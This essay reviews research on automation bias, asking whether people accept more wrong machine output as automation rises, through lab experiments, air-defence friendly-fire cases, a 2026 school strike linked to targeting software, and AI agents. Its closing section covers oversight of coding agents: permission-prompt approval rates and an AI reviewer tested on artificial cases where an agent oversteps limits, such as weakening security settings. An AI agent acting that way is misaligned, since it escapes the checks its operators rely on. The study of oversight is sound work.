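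These objections are weaker against the distinctions between individual steps. For any one action, it is usually possible to find out whether it needs someone's approval, whether someone can cancel it in time, and whether that person will be there. A hospital can answer those questions separately for ordering a drug, changing a dose and sending a reminder, without assigning its software an overall level.

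## Whether people accept wrong output more often at higher levels

Many researchers have expected people to accept a larger share of a machine's wrong outputs as it takes over more of the work. Manzey and colleagues predicted this before running the first of their two spacecraft experiments. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that recommends an action replaces the operator's own analysis of the case.
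2. An operator who has not analysed the case has less to compare the machine's output with.
3. So operators accept wrong recommendations more often than wrong information.

In the dosing example, a wrong statement about the kidneys still leaves the doctor to choose a dose, whereas a recommended dose does not.

The argument gives a reason to expect acceptance to jump at the level where the aid starts making recommendations, but not to keep rising at higher levels. If the doctor has already stopped thinking about the dose when the aid recommends one, an aid that also sends the order saves her some typing but no further thought. Part of the jump might come earlier, since an aid that states "the kidneys are healthy" has already done some of the analysis.

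### Information compared with recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990) ran one of the first direct tests. People in a simulated air-defence task had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some had an aid that identified the aircraft, and others had one that recommended whether to engage. Wrong recommendations damaged performance more than wrong identifications did.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) tested the same step with 27 commercial pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The location matters because a pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but raises it to recover from a tailplane stall. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do. The displays were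 right 70% of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking of the controls or airframe that icing causes, which gave pilots evidence independent of the displays.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At those rates, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of cases, more often than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

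These figures don't separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did more damage when it came as a command, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to pilots following the aid even though the shaking contradicted it.

In the third experiment, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), 18 people played a command-and-control simulation in which they chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others gave increasing help with the decision. When the aids were right 80% of the time, wrong advice about the decision reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When they were right 60% of the time, both reduced it. Accuracy fell furthest when an aid named a single best choice.

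The result at 60% does not fit the argument well, since the advantage of information over recommendations should not depend on how often the aid is right. Perhaps people with an 80% reliable aid had relaxed enough to accept its recommendations without question, while those with a 60% reliable aid were wary of everything. If so, the difference could be larger with a good commercial product, which is right far more than 80% of the time. But 18 participants are too few to show whether this explanation is correct.

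### Performance is not acceptance

These three experiments measured how well people performed when the aid was wrong, which is closely related to, but different from, how often they accepted wrong output. For example, a pilot who follows a wrong command may act sooner than one who must first work out what a wrong status display implies, and so have less time to recover. The command display would then cause more stalls even if both groups believed their displays equally often.

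A second problem comes from measuring the harm of a wrong output as the drop from performance with a right one. Suppose people decide correctly 85% of the time with accurate information and 95% of the time with accurate recommendations, and both groups fall to 60% when the aid is wrong. Recommendations then look more harmful, with a drop of 35 points compared with 25 for information, but only because they helped more when they were right. Both groups are equally bad at catching the errors.

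That can't fully explain the icing result, because Bragg and colleagues report that the status display led to fewer errors when the information was wrong, not just a smaller drop in performance. But according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, the difference between status and command displays did not reappear in a later study of the icing task, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). That study had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each, and mainly tested whether it helps pilots to see the aid's confidence from moment to moment.

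### The same message as a flag and as an instruction

A larger experiment changed little except the wording. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line to 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

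Some participants saw no AI output. Others saw output from GPT-2, an early language model, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence. Under the instructions, both wordings implied the same choice. The researchers had trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim, and another to treat all groups alike. They assigned race and religion to the summaries at random.

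Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. With recommendations from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With flags from the same model, decisions did not differ significantly by race or religion.

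Adam and colleagues also estimated how much the model's recommendation to call the police raised the odds that a participant would choose to call them. An odds ratio of 1 means the recommendation had no effect.

| Participants | Biased model, recommendation | Unbiased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag | Unbiased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.82 | 2.74 | 0.87 | 1.57 |
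| Non-experts | 3.82 | 2.87 | 0.99 | 1.18 |

If a clinician would call the police in half of the cases where the model didn't suggest it, odds 2.82 times as high would mean calling them in about 74% of the cases where it did.

This experiment is probably the best evidence that recommendations influence people more than information does, because the samples were large, the assignment was random and both forms came from the same models. It is weaker evidence about commission errors. The calls had no agreed right answers, so the experiment measures how far people followed the model, not how often they accepted something false. Non-experts also almost entirely ignored the unbiased model's flags, and an aid that people ignore causes few commission errors but is of little use. Clinicians seemed more discerning because they followed the unbiased model's flags and not the biased model's, though the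 uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap, so the difference may be partly chance.

The result also supports the argument's conclusion more than its premises. Everyone read the same summary, and the flag "risk of violence" already contains the judgement that matters, so it left hardly any analysis for a recommendation to replace. Perhaps being told what to do makes people feel less responsible for the choice. That would fit Skitka's finding that students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid followed more of its wrong directives.

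### Three aids with the same wrong diagnosis

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues directly counted how many participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and the number did not rise with the degree of automation. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group managed the simulated life-support system by hand, and the other three each used a different one of the team's three aids. All three aids gave the same diagnosis when a fault occurred but differed in how much they did about it. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, and then a wrong one.

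| Aid | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50.0%) |
| Diagnosis, list and automatic repair | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

The differences between the three aids were not significant. Students with any of the aids did much worse than those working alone, 13 of 14 of whom identified the fault correctly. These figures suggest that most of the errors came from receiving the diagnosis, and that the machine's later actions added few.

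But the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect of the later steps. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so one student changes a group's error rate by seven percentage points. If five of 14 students err with one aid, about 11 or 12 of 14 would have to err with another for the difference to be statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the most and least automated aids runs from about 43 points fewer errors to 29 points more, which is compatible with a large rise, a large fall or no change.

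Other results from the same laboratory suggest that the degree of automation is not the main influence on how often people accept wrong output. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies with one type of aid, which gave a diagnosis and suggested what to do about it. In one, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did. In their own second experiment, about 20% of the students who had not previously seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 36% for the same type of aid in their first experiment. The rate varied more between experiments using one type of aid than between the three aids in a single experiment.

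The amount of thinking needed between the diagnosis and the action may also matter. In the spacecraft task, the students had learned a procedure for every fault, so those who believed the diagnosis had little left to decide, and the list of actions mostly saved them from having to remember the procedure. A pilot who learns that there is ice on the tailplane has to recall an unusual response and carry it out against habit, while feeling the aircraft shake. That gives the pilot more opportunity to reconsider, which a command display removes. This could explain why recommendations made a difference in the icing experiment and not in the spacecraft one, but nobody seems to have tested it.

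### Does the machine replace the operator's analysis?

The first premise is only partly true of the students in the spacecraft experiment. While the aids were working properly, students opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and this did not differ significantly between the aids or decline over time. They gave up looking at readings that were useful but not essential, which seems a sensible way to save effort. In the final block, Manzey and colleagues took the aids away, and students diagnosed faults faster than before they had used one, and just as accurately. People who had stopped analysing would probably have got worse. However, these students had received hours of training and an explicit warning to check the aid, which many users of commercial AI never get.

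There are some signs that students checked less with the most automated aid. They took an average of 20.9 seconds to start a repair, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two groups. Finding a repair in a menu takes longer than clicking to confirm, which may explain a little of that gap. The stronger evidence comes from the most complicated faults, which students could verify only by intervening in the system and watching what happened. The group with the most automated aid skipped more of the verification steps than the others did. They opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions, perhaps because they never had to perform any when making a repair.

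More automation reduced checking where checking was laborious, but acceptance of the wrong diagnosis did not rise to match. One reason is that checking often failed to prevent the error. Of the 18 students who accepted the diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that more automation can lead to more checking. They used essentially the same simulation and compared three kinds of help: a computerised guide to finding faults, an aid that diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery, and an aid that also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In 10% of trials, the support failed completely and operators had to manage alone. This slowed their fault-finding more if they had been using the advisory aid than if they had been using the aid that also carried out the recovery. Operators with the most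 automated aid had used the time it saved them to examine the fault.

This result contradicts the idea that every step up the scale makes people think less, but it doesn't show that they accept fewer errors. In those failure trials the aid stopped helping but gave no wrong advice that people could accept. Manzey and colleagues add that time pressure differed between the conditions and that strong practice effects make the result harder to interpret.

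The two experiments also differed in whether operators gained anything by approving quickly. In the study by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid waited for a fixed time before acting, so operators had time to check and gained nothing by approving early. In the one by Manzey and colleagues, the repair began as soon as the student confirmed it, so checking delayed it. The level of automation alone doesn't determine whether people check. It also matters whether checking delays the action and, when the aid acts after a fixed time, whether the operator is there to use that time.

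### Does an analysis of one's own protect the operator?

The second premise is better supported, as long as "analysis" means more than having the evidence. The 14 students without an aid and the 11 who were misled after opening everything had access to the same readings. The unaided students had to work out a diagnosis from them, and all but one succeeded. The 11 already had a diagnosis and only needed to notice that the readings didn't fit it. People in this experiment were much worse at noticing a mismatch than at working out the answer, even though noticing a mismatch sounds easier.

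The pilots' responses also suggest this. They could check the display against the shaking they felt, but they had to interpret that shaking, and inaccurate displays did the most harm in icing conditions that pilots didn't know well. Similarly, West Point cadets, who were good at identifying aircraft without help, switched to an AI's wrong answer about half as often as members of the public.

If this is right, it matters most whether operators reach their own conclusion before they see the aid's. An aid's level of automation is only a rough guide to that. A display that reads "tailplane ice" counts only as information, but it can pre-empt the pilot's judgement as completely as a command can. A recommendation is more than information, but it doesn't pre-empt a doctor's judgement if it appears after she has written down her own dose.

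### Decisions under time pressure

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, applied the argument to military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She accepts that high levels of automation often work best for rigid tasks in which failures are unlikely. She advises against them for air traffic control and military command, where conditions change quickly and no decision aid can be perfectly reliable. She expects operators there to accept the aid's recommendations because they have little time to look for contrary evidence.

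Her evidence comes from other researchers' laboratory experiments and from accidents. A prominent example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The system could engage targets automatically, leaving operators only seconds to veto its decision.

Cases like these show that the danger is real, but they can't show that acceptance rises with the level of automation. Investigators study the shots that went wrong, and there is no comparable record of how often crews overruled the system or of how the same crews would have done with a less automated one. The Patriot cases also combine a high level of automation with extreme time pressure, and an experiment would have to vary the two independently to separate their effects. Time pressure alone may not increase acceptance, since a ten-second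 countdown did not make pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues abandon a correct estimate more often after wrong advice.

Bragg and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite for pilots' displays. They say command displays may be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately to an urgent problem such as a stall, even though some commands will be wrong. They prefer status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very dangerous. The two positions are compatible if urgent commands save more aircraft when they are right than they endanger when they are wrong. A pilot in a stall loses a lot by hesitating. A missile crew may also lose a lot by holding its fire if the target really is a missile, but it can't undo a mistaken shot. Neither recommendation follows from the acceptance rate alone, because each also depends on the consequences of acting wrongly or too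 late.

### Which steps the evidence supports

| Step up the scale | Evidence that people accept more wrong output | Evidence against, or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| From no aid to a diagnosis | Wrong answers rose from 1 of 14 to 6 of 14 in the spacecraft task | One small experiment |
| From information to a recommendation | Aircraft identification, icing, targeting and the crisis calls | The icing result did not reappear; 6 of 14 against 7 of 14 in the spacecraft task |
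| From a recommendation to execution after approval | Less checking of complicated faults | 7 of 14 against 5 of 14 in the spacecraft task |
| From approval to veto | Accidents such as those with the Patriot | More checking in the study by Lorenz and colleagues, which did not measure acceptance |

The evidence that people accept wrong output more often at higher levels is strongest for the step from information to a recommendation. Four experiments with quite different tasks and participants, one with more than 900 people, point to a rise at this step. A 2014 meta-analysis also found a turning point there, but for performance after automation failures in general. A rise in acceptance is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain. Three of the four experiments measured performance instead of acceptance, and the fourth measured influence on decisions that had no agreed right answer.

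The jump from no aid to a diagnosis was larger in the one experiment that measured it, and is consistent with what happened when radiologists and other professionals received wrong suggestions from AI. This is a reason to question whether "information only" is the safe end of the scale.

There is no good evidence that people accept more wrong output when the machine also carries out its recommendation. The only direct comparison found slightly fewer errors, but the groups were too small to show much. There seems to be no experiment comparing how many wrong outputs people accept when the machine needs their approval with how many they accept when it acts unless they veto. A hospital that switches from approval to veto will let through wrong orders that the doctor doesn't read, but it has no strong reason to think she will judge the orders she does read less well.

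## Whether each accepted error does more harm at higher levels

A machine at a higher level can do more harm even if people accept no larger a share of its wrong outputs, because each error they accept may cost more. Expected harm is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = number of outputs × share that are wrong × acceptance rate for wrong output × cost of each accepted error

Two hypothetical aids each produce 1,000 outputs. The first only gives advice. The second is more accurate and also carries out its recommendations once the operator approves them.

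| | Wrong outputs | Acceptance rate for wrong output | Accepted errors | Cost of each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory aid | 100 (10%) | 30% | 30 | 1 unit | 30 units |
| More automated aid | 20 (2%) | 80% | 16 | 5 units | 80 units |

Operators of the second aid let through about half as many errors, although they accept a much larger share of the wrong outputs. The second aid still does more than twice as much total harm, because each error is five times as harmful. It would be safer than the first aid if each error were less than about 1.9 times as harmful (30 ÷ 16).

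The harm per error in this formula is the average for the errors that people accept, which can differ from the average for all the machine's errors. Suppose half of an aid's wrong outputs would each do nine units of harm and the other half one unit, for an average of five. If the operator accepts 10% of the serious errors and 90% of the trivial ones, the errors she accepts do an average of 1.8 units of harm. An operator who focuses on the dangerous cases can therefore have a high acceptance rate and do little harm.

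The formula leaves out the harm operators cause by rejecting correct output or acting too late, which can matter most in an emergency.

### From acceptance to damage

An overdose of a drug that damages hearing does the same harm whether a doctor typed the order or a machine sent it. But the machine's level can affect whether anyone stops the order in time:

cost of an accepted error = damage if nobody stops it × chance that nobody stops it

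Suppose a doctor approves a wrong dose that would do 100 units of damage if the patient received it. If a pharmacist and then a nurse each catch half of the wrong orders that reach them, the doctor's error does an average of 25 units of damage. If the software instead sends the approved order straight to an infusion pump, the same error does all 100.

Speed increases the harm in the same way, because people have no time to reconsider an order that takes effect within seconds. The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An agent that books appointments without asking anyone may do far less damage per error than an aid that only advises surgeons, because a hospital can correct a wrong booking the next day but a surgeon can't put back a healthy kidney.

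A faulty aid can also repeat the same error in many places. A doctor who misremembers a dose harms only her own patients, while a faulty aid in 50 hospitals can harm patients in all of them. Errors that arrive together can overwhelm the people handling them, though they may also be easier to notice, since a pharmacist who sees 20 identical odd orders in one afternoon will probably ask why.

However, a machine with little authority can still repeat an error and cause great harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. The software, which was not AI, only reported what the accounts supposedly showed. People decided to prosecute, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong. Each step was slow, and a person could have stopped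 it.

### Operators who are out of practice

Higher automation could also make errors more harmful by leaving operators less able to recover from them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But because the machine does the routine work, operators lose the practice they need for the rare cases when they must take over, so they need more training than before. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, adds that automation often reduces manual work most of the time but increases mental workload at critical moments.

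Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that as a system gains more automation and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over. In terms of the formula, an improvement that makes wrong outputs rarer could raise both the acceptance rate and the harm from each error. Total harm would not necessarily rise, because a machine that almost never fails may be safer than an unreliable one even if its operator cannot take over when it does.

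The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 illustrates the problem Bainbridge described. As Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall amid many alarms. The crash raised concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills. The autopilot was off and the stall warning was correct, so this doesn't look like a commission error. But a pilot who discovers late that she has followed a wrong output needs the same flying skills to recover.

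Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. These accidents show that the problem is real but not that automation made flying more dangerous, since nobody can list the accidents it prevented. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that automation has made flying safer overall.

Operators may also fail to notice that they have lost track of a situation. Endsley's review of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they actually understood it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot made them more aware of what was happening, while 45% said it had made them more complacent. Operators who wrongly think they are well informed have no reason to slow down or look for more information.

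### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the concept of degree of automation, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) argues that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the machine is right and greater problems when it fails. The main evidence for this "lumberjack effect" is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two other colleagues.

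The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero, and also by how well people performed, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order), and averaged the results.

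| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit for routine work was clear. The losses in awareness and in performance after a breakdown were weaker but statistically significant. The trade-off seemed sharpest in the six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for choosing an action, where the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Wickens and his colleagues concluded that the losses are most likely to begin when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. But the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments,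 both by Manzey's team, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown.

These results also can't show how much more harm each accepted error does at higher levels. Ranks show whether performance got worse but not by how much, so they can't support a figure like the fivefold increase in the invented example. In this analysis, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, not as a breakdown. The performance figures therefore show how well people manage once they know the machine has failed, which is only one influence on how much harm an error does.

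One of the 18 experiments, which Wickens ran with three colleagues, did give people wrong guidance. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles to a target. Some steered by hand without help, some by hand along a line on the screen, and others let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice and six trials with correct guidance, the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. Participants with the autopilot did worst on this trial, while those steering by hand along the line did little worse than those steering without help.

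More wrong outputs took effect with the autopilot, but the experiment doesn't show that each one did more harm, because hitting the table was equally bad in every group. The spacecraft experiment found no such increase when students only had to approve a repair. The difference may be that a person steering by hand has to keep making movements and can stop, whereas a person watching an autopilot has to interrupt it.

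### The dispute over realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the experiments in the meta-analysis tested students on laboratory tasks after a few hours of training. Only four of the 18 used other participants, and they found little sign of the trade-off in those four. However, only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. It found no effect of the degree of automation, but one experiment isn't enough to draw a conclusion about all skilled work.

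Jamieson and Skraaning published their own test in 2019, using a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant's control room. Software guided crews through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, which they carried out manually and with three increasing degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, the crews performed no worse with more automation, and they scored better on a test of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

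Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the failure was in a plant valve, while the software guiding the crews kept working. A good aid should help people deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong advice. This objection seems decisive, and it also means the study provides little evidence about commission errors, because the crews had no wrong output to accept.

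Another good objection is that the awareness test asked operators how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. Its groups of eight crews may have been too small to reveal a real loss.

The remaining objection, from Wickens and colleagues, is that Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the operators' reports of feeling more out of touch as automation increased. This is less convincing. According to Endsley's review, people judge their own awareness badly, so these reports are weak evidence for either side.

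The dispute does not overturn the laboratory finding, but it does not show whether the finding holds for experienced professionals, which Wickens and colleagues themselves call an open question. It also leaves unmeasured how much harm an accepted error does, though real accidents give some idea.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Missile launches are fast and irreversible, so the claim that each accepted error does more harm at higher levels of automation should be most plausible there. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two US air-defence systems with very similar levels of automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. With either system, the crew can identify each aircraft themselves or leave that to the machine. They can also let it pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire without asking while they watch and can halt the engagement.

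The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. The Navy preferred to have people make the decisions, often had several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and warned them in training that parts of AEGIS could fail.

The Army had good reason to choose fully automatic mode, because Patriot crews using it successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005, *The Human Side of Automation*). But Hawley and colleagues judged the number of attacks on friendly forces unacceptable and traced them to misclassified radar objects.

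In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement after the system misidentified its target. Confirming it was a commission error if the crew had time to obtain contrary evidence. When the system fired by itself, it is harder to tell whether a crew that didn't intervene had accepted the classification or run out of time. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents and blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays and procedures.

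The confirmed launches also suggest that requiring approval would not have been enough to prevent such deaths, and a missile does the same damage whether a person confirmed the launch or failed to stop it.

AEGIS was involved in a much deadlier error under the Navy's more cautious approach. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack, reported a descending military one. This was not a commission error, because the crew misread or overlooked correct output, and following it would have saved the passengers.

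The difference in deaths depended mainly on who was aboard the aircraft, and the incidents happened 15 years apart in different wars. The lower death toll of three in the Patriot incidents therefore doesn't mean that human control is a hundred times as harmful. The incidents do show that the weapon and its target can affect the harm an error does far more than the level of automation can.

### The school in Minab

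On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the software helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

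According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined data from radar, satellites, drones and other sources, identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that it can suggest targets. When Maven suggests a target and leaves the decision to a person, it is at about level 4 on the ten-level scale.

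Press reports disagree about what went wrong. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list the US had built up over decades. Analysts missed signs of the school in satellite images, such as new walls and a separate entrance, and either missed public information about it or failed to add it to the database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note and the military's systems did not share information.

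Later reports give AI a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline overstates that finding. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

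Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems used in the war largely worked as programmed. That could be true even if Maven recommended the school, because software that works as programmed can still pass on an outdated record.

The Pentagon has made little public. In March, US Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That month, the New York Times reported that the military had preliminarily found that the US was responsible and had used outdated targeting data (cited in Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026). Airwars notes that by June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*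 (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials intended to hold back the review until after the November elections. On 23 October, EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished.

Whether the strike was a commission error depends on facts that are still missing:

| If this is what happened | Was it a commission error? |
|---|---|
| Maven recommended the site and a reviewer approved it without checking evidence within reach | Yes |
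| Maven recommended the site and a reviewer checked everything within reach but found nothing wrong | No, an ordinary misjudgement |
| People took the site from their own list and used Maven only to plan the attack | No, outdated human intelligence |

The rival accounts may both be partly true. People could have entered the wrong information in the database years earlier, and Maven could then have turned it into a recommendation. Maven's output would then be wrong even though the original mistake was human. This would resemble the aid that displays an old kidney test as the current one.

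There was certainly evidence against striking the target. The 2019 note may have been out of the reviewers' reach, but Albergotti writes that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. It is less clear whether the reviewers had time to do one. He says that they would normally have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. More than 1,000 targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, although many people presumably shared the work. A reviewer could easily spend ten minutes checking each of five targets, but doing the same for 500 would take about 83 hours.

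The same missiles would have killed the same children at Minab if the target had come from a paper list, so the strike isn't good evidence that each accepted error does more harm at a higher level. It is better evidence that producing more outputs is dangerous. O'Connor reports that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month, and that former officials think the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. If staff approve ten times as many targets and the rest of the formula stays the same, they should expect ten times as many wrong strikes. If they also have less time to check each target, the acceptance rate will probably rise.

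Deciding whether this strike was a commission error would require a record of what Maven showed the reviewers, what they looked at before approving the target, and whether any of them could have opened the 2019 note.

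## AI agents that plan and act

An AI agent can ask its operator to accept a plan, a request for permission or a finished result. Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks a coding agent for a program that works out what each member owes. The agent may first list the steps it plans to take. While it works, it may ask before running certain commands, such as one that deletes old files. At the end it hands over the program, along with its own account of what it did and which tests passed. An agent near the top of the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues may deliver only the finished result.

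The treasurer can compare the plan with what she asked for, and she can judge a command if she knows what it would do. The finished program is harder to check, because she didn't write it and most of what she knows about it comes from the agent.

### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. It wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

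| Who controlled the plan | Who controlled the execution | Correct results | Confidence, compared with full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | 54% | |
| Agent | User | 53% | Lower in the execution |
| User | Agent | 47% | Lower in the plan |
| User | User | 56% | Lower in both |

People were most confident when the agent did everything, although the differences in accuracy were not significant. Those who took part in the work may have felt less confident because they saw more of what could go wrong, or because the work was tiring.

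The researchers rated three of the agent's six plans as good and three as flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, and so all judged the same ones, about 87% trusted the good plans and about 87% trusted the flawed ones. A flawed plan didn't always lead to a wrong result, so this doesn't necessarily show a complete failure to tell them apart. The fully automatic agent got the right result 78% of the time with the flawed credit card plan, so trusting that plan was fairly reasonable.

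Trust in the plan for a currency task was misplaced. The plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out. In the fully automatic condition, 89% of people trusted this plan, as did 80% of those who could correct only the execution. Letting people edit the plan helped little. Only 10% to 13% of them got a correct result, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule. He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the task required.

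People also damaged good plans by editing them. In an alarm-setting task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when left alone and 75% of the time when people could edit its plan first. Letting people control the execution was more useful in a travel task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Their control raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

These figures are not acceptance rates, because participants who couldn't edit a plan couldn't reject it either and could only report how much they trusted it. Current agents make fewer planning mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the remaining mistakes probably look at least as plausible.

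### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

Developers have much more data on permission requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of them, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Such numbers suggest that people click "approve" without reading, but they can't show it, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. The approval rate mixes two things:

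approval rate = (share of requests that are safe × share of safe requests approved) + (share that are dangerous × acceptance rate for wrong output)

Two users can have the same approval rate even when one accepts all the wrong output and the other accepts none. For example, each might receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. If the first user rejects 30 safe requests, and the second rejects the ten dangerous ones plus 20 safe ones that she finds unnecessary, both have an approval rate of 97%.

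Real data from OpenAI show the same thing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI reviewing requests from the company's coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of real internal requests. It refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by weakening security settings. The reviewer approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do and still stopped most of the dangerous actions in the test.

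The approval rate also leaves out requests that users never see. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

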